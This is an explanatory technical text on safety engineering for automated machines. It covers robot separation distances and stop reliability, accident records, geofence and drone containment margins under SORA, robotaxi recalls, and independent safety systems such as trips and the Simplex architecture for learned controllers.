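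A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, usually a horizontal one, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when a person enters the inner field and runs at full speed when both fields are clear. When a person is in the warning field only, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance. If the inner field ends 1 metre from the robot and the outer one at 3 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2 metres away. A scanner near the floor detects a worker's legs but not arms stretched out above the scanned plane. Objects can block its view, and a production manager frustrated by false stops can ask someone to shrink the fields.

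When a technician has to work inside the fence while the robot has power, for example to teach it a new path, the technician holds an enabling switch, which usually has three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is half-pressed. Letting go or squeezing hard triggers a protective stop, because a frightened person may do either. The switch detects only the technician's grip, so the technician has to notice the danger, and a limit on the robot's speed gives more time to do so. Tape around the switch defeats it. A second person in the cell relies entirely on the technician's attention for protection.

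Force and speed limits provide no separation at all. The robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure. Sensors in the joints or in a soft skin can detect the contact and stop the arm, but the first impact comes before they respond, so the robot must already be moving slowly. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k. Pressing it until it pushes back with the greatest permitted force, F, takes this much energy:

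E = F² / 2k

The impact must not deliver more than that. If m_r is the effective mass of the robot and m_h that of the body part, the highest permitted speed is:

v = √(2E / μ), where μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Suppose F is 200 newtons, k is 50,000 newtons per metre, the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms and the body part's is 2.5 kilograms. Then E is 0.4 joules, μ is 2 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.63 metres per second. Doubling the robot's mass lowers the limit only to 0.60 metres per second, because the body part is light enough to move away when struck. Halving the permitted force halves the speed limit.

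A hand caught between the arm and a table cannot move away. ISO 10218-2 therefore distinguishes clamping from a passing blow, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. The standard also includes pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad contact. Later fitting a sharper gripper or mounting a table within the arm's reach can cause contact to exceed these limits, even if the safety settings stay the same.

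### How far away the robot must stay

When people and a robot share a space without a fence, the robot can keep its distance instead. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. At every moment the gap between person and robot must be large enough for the robot to stop before they meet. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the rule from ISO/TS 15066, here with the two measurement errors combined:

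S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + C + Z

The person walks at speed v_h during both the reaction time t_r and the stopping time t_s. The robot continues at speed v_r until it reacts, then travels its braking distance b. The term C allows for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z for errors in the measured positions of person and robot.

The table uses illustrative values: a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a robot speed of 1.0 metres a second, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 metres and combined allowances of 0.20 metres. Only the reaction time differs between the columns. The longer reaction time might be that of a slow learned component that detects people in camera images.

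| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot stops | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required separation | 1.09 m | 2.13 m |

Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, because person and robot are both still moving at full speed. Engineers can also fix the distance and calculate the robot's maximum speed. If a worker is 1.09 metres away and the braking force is constant, the robot with the faster detector may move at 1.0 metre a second, but the one with the slower detector may move at only about 0.09, which is too slow for most tasks.

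A fast arm can need little separation from people if the system reacts quickly. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres a second, excluding the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. The calculation uses a reaction time of only 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of the robot's control loop. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) adds the time needed to detect the worker, including any processing on a remote computer. With a learned detector, detection can easily be the largest part of the reaction time.

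The rule for light curtains in ISO 13855 has the same structure. K × T corresponds to the person's movement, and there is no term for the robot's movement because the distance is measured to a fixed danger zone. The 2024 edition adds a calculation for dangers that move, but for robots, ISO 10218-2 takes precedence wherever the two standards differ. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 covers the separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow. The limits for force and pressure on the body are in an informative annex, which offers guidance.

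Unlike a fence, a calculated separation distance is only as accurate as its inputs, which change while the robot is in use. Heat, heavier loads, worn brakes and dirty sensors can increase the separation the robot needs. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the brakes weaken and the sensing error increases by 10 centimetres. The required separation rises by almost a metre to 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 of the increase. A robot that still keeps 2.0 metres away would be 0.86 metres too close, but its safety system would report no fault.

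Recalculating the distance during operation can correct for such changes and save time. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, the system surrounds each link of the arm with an imaginary sphere and recalculates its radius every tenth of a second. The spheres grow as the arm speeds up and shrink as it slows. The system added 11 per cent to production time compared with running without any safety intervention. That figure comes from one installation and does not measure how many injuries the system prevented.

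Finer tracking can also allow different distances for different parts of the body. The camera system in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) measured distances between points on the worker and points on the robot, so the robot slowed but did not stop when the worker's elbow came too close. If something blocked the camera's view, the system could misplace those points and get the distance wrong. Depth cameras had no safety rating at that time. ISO 13855 now covers some stereo-vision devices, but further rules determine whether a learned detector may perform a safety function.

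### How reliable the stop must be

A robot that keeps the right distance still needs a stop that works. Machinery engineers grade this reliability by performance level (PL), from a to e, with e the strictest, or by safety integrity level (SIL). The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for almost every safety function. The 2025 edition instead lists the functions separately with a default level for each, and IBF Solutions' article, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives four examples:

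| Function | What it must achieve | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | End the dangerous movements that the protective device controls | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling switch | Trigger a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keep speed to 250 mm a second or less | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Emergency stop | End all dangerous movements | PL c or SIL 1 |

PL d and SIL 2 both require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and pressing a button, so engineers treat it as a supplement to the protective stop and are not allowed to rely on it as the main protection. This is why it has the lowest requirement in the table.

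Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the list as informative, but ISO's table of contents marks the annex on safety-function performance as normative. On 7 September 2026 the European Union added both parts of the standard to its official list under the Machinery Directive. Manufacturers who follow them are now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements those parts cover.

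### Accident records

Layne searched the short accident descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches. He found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 cases the description mentioned that a robot had struck the person while moving under its own power. Only seven of the 41 robots were mobile.

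Maintenance was under way in 24 of the 41 deaths, or 58.5 per cent. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths named the task, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. Layne treats such counts as minimums, because many descriptions were brief and his search terms may have missed some deaths. The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 8 of 19 in the first half of the period to 16 of 22 in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed.

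The study mentions a cell, cage or curtain in 24.4 per cent of cases, but does not record whether these were working, whether a gate was open or whether a guard had been removed. A worker usually has to get past the guards to clear a jam or clean a sensor, so the strongest barriers are often out of use during the work most often involved in the deaths. Layne also describes several investigated accidents in which the machine restarted unexpectedly. In one, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. In another, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a worker. In neither case would a fence have protected a person already beside the machine. For traditional robots, Layne mainly recommends respecting the guarded area and cutting and locking out the power during non-routine work.

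Non-fatal injuries show a different pattern. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched insurance claims in the same way and had three reviewers check each possible match. They confirmed 1,076 claims, of which 85 per cent involved only medical treatment or no more than seven days off work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 57.9 per cent of the claims, and overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, caused another 20.6 per cent. The robot was caged in 13.9 per cent of claims and uncaged in 31.2 per cent, and the reviewers could not tell in the remaining 54.8 per cent.

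These figures do not show that uncaged robots are more dangerous, because some information is missing and nobody knows how many hours people worked near either kind of robot. Annual claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped. However, the study has no comparison group to separate the effect of standards from the effects of better robots or changes in employment.

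*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* examines severe injuries reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to Suresh and colleagues, it covers 77 incidents between 2015 and 2022. It concludes that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs, and that measures to reduce harm after contact should concentrate on finger amputations. A scanner that detects legs near the floor meets neither need. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

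None of these studies measures how much protection a particular barrier gives. To measure this, researchers would need records of working hours, the barriers in place and the near misses in which a barrier worked. The case for fences and protective stops therefore rests more on engineering than on accident statistics.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most machine safety depends on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. An emergency stop for a fixed arm can open two heavy switches, called contactors, to cut power to the motors, and the arm then coasts or brakes to a standstill. Engineers call this immediate removal of power Stop Category 0. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its safe state is to stand still and balance, which requires working motors, sensors and control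 software.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) call this problem the fail-passive gap. They built a test cell to find out where established methods stop working. A Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, picks up and puts down a cube in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A conveyor encloses most of the space, and a light curtain covers the open side. If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless command and the robot stops walking and stands. It also stands still if the connection fails. After any stop, a person has to reset the system before the robot can move again.

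Engineers can assess the equipment outside the robot by ordinary methods. In a comparable Siemens system for conventional machines, the detection part has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the controller and its modules have about 5. Both rates are low enough for PL e. Contactors then cut the power. In the humanoid, the last step depends instead on a walking controller running on a computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues have no failure rate for that step, so they do not claim a certified level for the stop as a whole. A better light curtain would not help, because the unrated computer comes after it.

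Timing a stop is also harder, because a robot with one foot in the air may have to finish its step before it can stand, which lengthens the stopping time and therefore the separation distance. Ding and colleagues mention another approach, in which a neural network predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. The prediction is a probability estimate, though, and certification requires a guarantee. Fencing off the whole area into which the robot could fall would be simpler and would make cutting the power safe for everyone outside, but the robot would lose much of the advantage of working in spaces built for people.

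BSI, the British standards body, has pointed out that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots in workplaces closed to the public, but not robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control.

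The project was still a working draft in mid-2025, but ISO has since sent out a committee draft for consultation. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version, on which work began in January 2026. According to ISO's public summary, the standard would cover all significant hazards of normal use and foreseeable misuse. The summary does not specify how a robot should stop or what it should do when it can no longer avoid a fall. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into workplaces, where designers would have to decide how much room to leave for a fall.

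## Boundaries for vehicles, drones and other mobile machines

Unlike a robot arm, which can reach only so far from its base, a vehicle or drone can leave the conditions it was designed for. Protected track prevents most of this problem on the Docklands Light Railway, which has run trains without drivers since 1987. The rails fix the route, so the control system sets only when a train moves and how fast, although someone can still fall from an open platform.

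McDermid and colleagues contrast such railways with machines that work in complex, changing and partly hidden surroundings, on tasks that nobody has fully defined. A person driving from York to London fills in the details of the task on the way, but in a driverless car the designers or a learned component must supply them.

A segregated track confines the machine and keeps everyone else out of its path. Without one, engineers usually need separate barriers for these two functions. A digital geofence is a boundary stored as map coordinates, which a computer compares with the machine's measured position. It can confine a machine, but it cannot stop a person from walking in. The fence around a freight yard keeps people out, but a loaded truck might drive through it.

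### The margin at the boundary

If a geofence triggered the brakes exactly at the edge of the permitted area, the truck would stop outside it. Engineers therefore place the trigger line further in. During the reaction time t, the truck continues at its speed v and covers a distance of v × t. It then brakes at a steady rate a, which takes v / a seconds at an average speed of v / 2, so it covers another v² / 2a. The truck may also be nearer the edge than its navigation unit indicates, by an error of up to e. Together these give the margin:

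d = v × t + v² / 2a + e

Suppose the yard truck from the earlier example had no speed cap and drove at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. With a reaction time of 1 second, a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 2 metres, the margin is 15 + 22.5 + 2 = 39.5 metres. Many yards could not spare that much space. At the truck's actual limit of 15 kilometres an hour, the margin is 7.9 metres. If wet concrete halves the braking rate, the margin grows to 62 metres at the higher speed and 9.6 metres at the lower. A speed cap therefore also makes the required margin less sensitive to the weather.

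Engineers can turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed at a given distance from the edge:

v = a × (√(t² + 2(d − e) / a) − t)

With 10 metres left on dry concrete, the truck may drive at up to 5.2 metres a second, or about 19 kilometres an hour. A controller that continuously applies this limit slows the truck as it approaches the edge, so it rarely has to brake hard.

The calculation resembles the one for keeping a robot away from a person, but it leaves out walking speed because the boundary doesn't move. Position error needs more care, because a navigation unit measures the position of its own antenna and engineers must add the distance from there to the furthest corner of the trailer. Satellite signals can also reflect off nearby buildings and shift the measured position by more than the calculation allows. If the unit can no longer confirm its accuracy, the truck should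 stop. An error in the stored map is harder to detect, because the truck will still stay accurately within the wrong boundary.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Large surface mines combine a fenced site with a digital boundary. Driverless haul trucks run inside an autonomous operating zone, and the mine controls who and what may enter it. Crewed vehicles permitted to enter carry equipment that reports their position, so the central system can direct the trucks around them. ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, covers the supporting systems and infrastructure as well as the machines.

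Inside the zone, each truck also has an exclusion zone that moves with it. The moving zone must be long because a haul truck is heavy and brakes gently. At 50 kilometres an hour, with an illustrative braking rate of 2 metres per second squared and the same reaction time and position error as before, the moving zone must extend 64 metres ahead of the truck. Two such trucks heading towards each other need 128 metres between them.

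The system can keep this distance only from vehicles that report their position. If a visitor's pickup has no position equipment, or the equipment has failed, the trucks have to detect the pickup with their own sensors. The gate check and the onboard sensors are therefore both necessary.

### Drones and the SORA method

No fence can hold a drone in the air, so aviation regulators divide the space around a flight into zones. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from national aviation authorities. It covers flights that carry too much risk for the general rules on small drones but not enough to need full aircraft certification. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out edition 2.5, the current one. The aim is to keep deaths on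 the ground below one per million flight hours, a rate comparable with crewed aviation. The zones, from the inside outwards, are:

- *Flight geography.* The drone stays here in normal flight. The British regulator calls this the flight volume.
- *Contingency volume.* This surrounds the flight geography. If the drone enters it, the crew must bring it back or end the flight safely.
- *Ground risk buffer.* This is a strip of ground around the contingency volume. A drone that leaves the contingency volume should come down here.
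- *Adjacent area.* This is the ground further out, where a drone might crash if it flew away out of control.

*AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance on the EU's drone rules from the European aviation agency EASA, shows how to calculate the sizes. The table gives its results for two drones that normally fly no higher than 100 metres.

| | Multirotor at 10 m/s | Fixed-wing drone at 30 m/s |
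|---|---|---|
| Errors in position, position-holding and map | 7 m | 7 m |
| Distance flown in a 1-second reaction time | 10 m | 30 m |
| Distance needed to stop or turn back | 5.1 m | 158.9 m |
| Width of contingency volume | 22.1 m | 195.9 m |
| Height of contingency volume | 113.1 m | 149.5 m |
| Ground risk buffer if only the power is cut | 48.8 m | 2,990 m |

The width of the multirotor's contingency volume follows the same formula as the truck's margin. The drone brakes by tilting, and at 45 degrees it slows at 9.81 metres per second squared, so it needs 10² / (2 × 9.81) = 5.1 metres to stop. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn round, which takes far more room.

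The ground risk buffer depends on how the flight ends. A multirotor without power falls for 4.8 seconds and travels 48 metres forwards, and EASA adds half the drone's width to that distance. In the fixed-wing example, the drone glides 20 metres for every metre of height it loses, so it can travel almost 3 kilometres. If the termination system also sets the control surfaces to prevent gliding, the buffer shrinks to 151 metres.

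A parachute softens the impact but lets the drone drift. If the same multirotor's parachute opens in 2 seconds and the drone then descends at 5 metres a second, the buffer must be 88 metres wide in a wind of 3 metres a second and 201 metres wide in a wind of 8 metres a second. The operator's wind limit therefore affects how much ground must be kept lightly populated, as well as whether the drone can hold its course.

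### From risk to assurance

Once the zones are drawn, JARUS grades the risk to people on the ground by the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density under the operational volume or in the buffer. Top speed means the fastest the drone can be commanded to fly, even if the operator plans to fly slowly. A separate grade, from a to d, reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. The two grades together give the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. The SAIL scale is different from the safety integrity levels used in industry.

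Take a drone 1.5 metres across with a top speed of 20 metres a second, in airspace graded b:

| Flight | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Over a suburb with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre | 6 | V |
| The same, with credit for buildings that shelter people | 5 | IV |
| The same, with a parachute of medium robustness as well | 4 | III |
| Over ground from which the operator excludes the public | 1 | II |

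Each one-point reduction in the ground risk class normally corresponds to a tenfold fall in the number of people at risk. The credit for shelter in buildings is based on a finding that people generally spend no more than about 10 per cent of their time outdoors, so an operator cannot claim it over an open-air concert.

The SAIL then determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, including ones on maintenance, crew training and the design of the drone. One objective requires safe weather conditions to be defined, measurable and adhered to. A wind limit in metres per second, with an instrument to check it, could meet this objective, but "no strong wind" would not. The required robustness for this objective is low at SAIL II, medium at SAIL III and high at SAIL V.

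JARUS rates a measure on how well it reduces risk and on how good the evidence for it is (its assurance). The lower rating sets the measure's robustness. At low assurance, the operator declares that the measure works. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, usually from tests or operations, and high assurance requires a competent third party to verify the claim. An excellent automatic wind limit therefore has low robustness if the operator only declares that it works.

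Containment, which means keeping the drone out of the adjacent area, has its own requirements. The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. JARUS uses the average population density for this area, because a drone that flies away could go in any direction. It also asks regulators to watch for applicants who add unneeded ground to the operational volume to make the adjacent area look safer.

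Under EASA's guidance, the probability that a drone leaves its operational volume must be less than one in 1,000 per flight hour for low or medium containment, and less than one in 10,000 for high containment. At medium and high containment, no single failure may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer, and developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could directly take it there. A learned controller would be hard to develop to such a standard, so designers have a strong reason to add a separate system that can end the flight.

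SORA applies to every level of automation and covers deaths among people not involved in the flight. It does not cover damage to critical infrastructure or, so far, collisions between drones. For displays by many drones, JARUS recommends looking for failures that could affect all of them at once.

### Widening the limits

Operators can earn wider limits through flight experience. EASA describes an operator approved at SAIL II to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control, the operator could move to SAIL III and fly over areas with up to 5,000, if all other conditions stay the same and the new areas bring no unaddressed hazards.

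The figure of 3,000 comes from a statistical rule. If losses of control occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours (3 / 3,000). That would meet the target of one death per million hours only if no more than one loss of control in 1,000 killed someone, so the population limit remains essential. EASA does not consider this kind of testing feasible at SAIL IV or above.

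EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added edition 2.5 to European guidance, while the guidance based on edition 2.0 remained in force. Since 31 March 2026, Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, has accepted only edition 2.5 for new authorisations (Traficom, 2026).

No equivalent method is universally used at sea. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) note that developers have mostly tested autonomous vessels case by case within narrow operating limits, and recommend widening those limits gradually. They expect many vessels to switch between autonomous and remote control during a single voyage. They also expect a mandatory international code by 2032.

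### Service areas and weather limits for robotaxis

A robotaxi operator cannot keep other people off the roads, so it limits where and when its cars drive. The service area is a set of mapped streets, and the booking system rejects trips outside it. Regulators can add conditions. In 2022, California allowed the robotaxi company Cruise to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog.

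Such limits can be too wide. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove into floodwater on a road in San Antonio, Texas, at reduced speed (Transport Topics, 2026). The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt. Waymo then suspended its service in the city for weeks, its longest shutdown until then (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, the software might let a vehicle slow down and then enter standing water on a faster road. A vehicle could do this after detecting a lane that might be impassable, according to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*. Better detection alone would not help in such a case, because the error lies in what the vehicle does next.

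A permanent software repair was not ready, so Waymo restricted the conditions in which its vehicles could drive. Its report to NHTSA (2026) describes weather-related controls and map changes that exclude conditions in which vehicles are more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. All the affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April, the day of the incident, and Waymo decided on the recall four days later.

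A weather limit of this kind has to use something the operator can measure or forecast. Rain is an imperfect substitute for flooding, since a road can stay under water after the rain stops or flood because of a storm upstream. Map restrictions close roads known to be prone to flash floods, but they don't cover a road that floods for the first time. Making both limits stricter reduces these gaps but also cancels more trips when the roads are dry.

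Waymo used the same approach two months later. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because, according to NHTSA (2026), they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could repair the software. A limit on freeways is much easier to enforce than one on construction zones, which move and may be missing from a map, but it also rules out many journeys that would have been safe.

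### When a fallback manoeuvre causes harm

A machine that reaches a limit needs a fallback manoeuvre, a planned action that takes it to a safe state. A multirotor can hover or land, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying or come down. For a car in traffic, stopping in the lane is simple, but another vehicle could hit it from behind. Pulling over to the kerb avoids that danger but requires the car to keep moving after something has gone wrong.

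On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. It then dragged her about 6 metres, at up to about 7 miles an hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

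California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. The pull-over had worked as programmed, but it was the wrong manoeuvre for this accident. The software selected it based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened.

A fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the perception that may just have failed. For a car, one reasonable rule is to stay still after any impact that might involve a person, until someone has checked around and beneath the vehicle. The yard truck already has a similar rule after a protective stop. Staying still can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or in rising water, so designers have to examine the fallback for each place where the machine may need it. McDermid and colleagues include this in the safe operating concept,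 which must cover how a machine enters and leaves its permitted conditions.

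## Independent shut-down of a learned controller

In the Cruise robotaxi, the same software that had misjudged the collision also selected the fallback. Process plants avoid this dependence by building two separate systems. The process control system runs the plant from minute to minute, comparing sensor readings with targets and adjusting valves and pumps. The safety instrumented system has its own sensor, logic unit and valve, and acts only when its reading reaches a fixed limit, called the trip point. It then takes the process to a safe state.

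The separation matters because the control system often causes the fault. Suppose a tank's level sensor sticks at 60 per cent and the target is 80. The controller keeps filling the tank, and a shut-down system that used the same sensor would never act. If the control valve has jammed open, no computer can close it. The safety system therefore needs a second valve in the same pipe, usually one that a spring closes if power or air pressure fails.

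This arrangement also works without a prediction of what the learned controller will do, which engineers cannot make. They can instead assume that one day it will do the worst thing the equipment physically allows, which depends on the pump and pipe sizes given on the data sheets. The assumption fails if the controller can interfere with the safety system, so it must not be able to change the trip point, bypass the sensor or reopen the valve after a trip. It may receive a copy of the safety sensor's readings over a one-way link.

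### Where to set the trip

Take a tank that a learned controller can fill at up to 0.5 per cent of its capacity per second. Detection and valve closure together take 12 seconds, and the safety sensor may be wrong by 2 per cent of capacity. If r is the fastest possible filling rate, t the response time and e the sensor error, the highest safe trip point is:

L = 100 − r × t − e = 100 − 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 92 per cent

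The trip must be set at 92 per cent or lower. This limit is calculated as if the inlet stayed fully open until the valve shut. In practice the flow falls as the valve closes, which leaves a small extra margin.

Each input can change during the life of the plant:

| Condition | Highest safe trip point |
|---|---|
| As designed | 92% |
| A second pump doubles the filling rate | 86% |
| A worn valve lengthens the response to 20 seconds | 88% |
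| A narrow plate in the inlet pipe halves the filling rate | 95% |

If the valve slows to 20 seconds and nobody moves the trip from 92 per cent, the level could reach 92 + 2 + 10 = 104 per cent, and the tank would overflow. The narrow plate reduces the overshoot by lowering the fill rate. Engineers may rely on this lower rate because the plate is a passive barrier that the learned controller cannot override. A history of slow filling by the controller is not enough reason to assume a low rate.

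The sensor can also read too high and trip the plant when the true level is only 90 per cent. To avoid needless shutdowns, the controller has to keep the true level below that. If its own sensor has the same 2 per cent error, it should keep its readings below 88 per cent. A controller trained to keep the tank as full as possible will tend to run close to whatever limit it meets, so its training should penalise high levels well before the trip. Engineers must also check that closing the inlet is safe for the equipment upstream, and work out separately how often the trip will fail when it is needed.

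### Switching while the state is recoverable

A trip can only stop the process, which is expensive in a plant and impossible for an aircraft in flight. The Simplex architecture keeps the machine running instead. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work published in 2001 by Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. A Simplex system contains a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe within known limits, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the machine.

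The monitor may leave the capable controller in charge only while the simple one could still rescue the situation. To write this as a condition, let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Let x be the present state, u the action that the capable controller proposes, and f(x, u, w) the state at the next check if a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, occurs in between. The rule is:

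Allow u if f(x, u, w) is in R for every disturbance w that the design allows for. Otherwise, switch to the simple controller.

If the system starts in R, it stays there, because every allowed action leads to another state in R and, by the definition of R, so does every action of the simple controller. The proof does not depend on how the capable controller works.

A tank that has not yet overflowed may already be unrecoverable. At 97 per cent with the inlet fully open, it will overflow because the inlet takes 12 seconds to close. The tank is recoverable only up to 94 per cent, so the trip is set at 92 to allow for sensor error. The trip is thus the most basic form of Simplex, in which the simple controller can only close a valve. A plant could add a gentler stage, in which a conventional level controller takes over from the learned one at 85 per cent and brings the tank back to 60 while production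 continues. The trip would remain at 92 in case the conventional controller also failed. The plant would also need a rule for returning to learned control, or the two controllers might keep alternating around 85.

Finding R is the difficult part. For a tank it takes one line of arithmetic, but for a machine with momentum it requires an accurate model of the machine and its disturbances. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems, covers the available methods. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes it as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Control theory can supply sets that a system provably never leaves, but these are typically conservative. If the limits are too tight, the learned component ends up behaving like the limiter and adds little benefit.

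### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

*Synergistic Simplex* addresses that loss of performance. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars in which a learned layer drives and a safety layer looks for obstacles by applying conventional geometry to laser measurements. If the learned layer misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. The safety layer has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the car's path.

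Bansal and colleagues add two-way communication between the learned layer and the safety layer. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer can send back the constraint it violates, such as the position of the obstacle, and request a new plan. The safety layer checks the new plan and brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. The learned layer also sends the safety layer its estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

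Designers of safety systems normally forbid this second link, because a wrong output from the learned layer could mislead the monitor. The paper permits it only for outputs that are independent of the function being monitored, which here is obstacle detection. The monitor may use lane detection, because neither function feeds into the other. It may not use the output of an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault there could disable both the detector and its monitor.

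The guarantee covers a missed obstacle on its own. It assumes that the obstacle is stationary or moving away, that every sensor works, and that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare the last assumption to relying on the brakes, since a car that misreads its lane is in danger anyway. The comparison is only partly convincing. Their own formulas show what happens when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of failure is then:

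- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex

With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, the results are 0.91, 0.10 and about 0.51. The paper calls the added risk marginal, but whether it is marginal depends on f₃, which the experiments did not measure. The definition of independence allows both functions to use the same sensor data, so a fault in a shared sensor could still make both fail.

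The main tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. The researchers recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, which reproduces the effect of not detecting it. They ran each arrangement ten times:

| | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
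| Obstacle in lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for those routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, and the lane information removed most of the needless stops. Routes with an obstacle in the lane do not count as completed because each run ended once the car had braked to a halt. CARLA's driving model could not accept external constraints, so the researchers tested replanning in a second simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links in one vehicle. The results show that the idea can work under its assumptions, but sixty short runs with perfect lane detection do not show how safe it would be on a road.

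### A chemical plant under learned control

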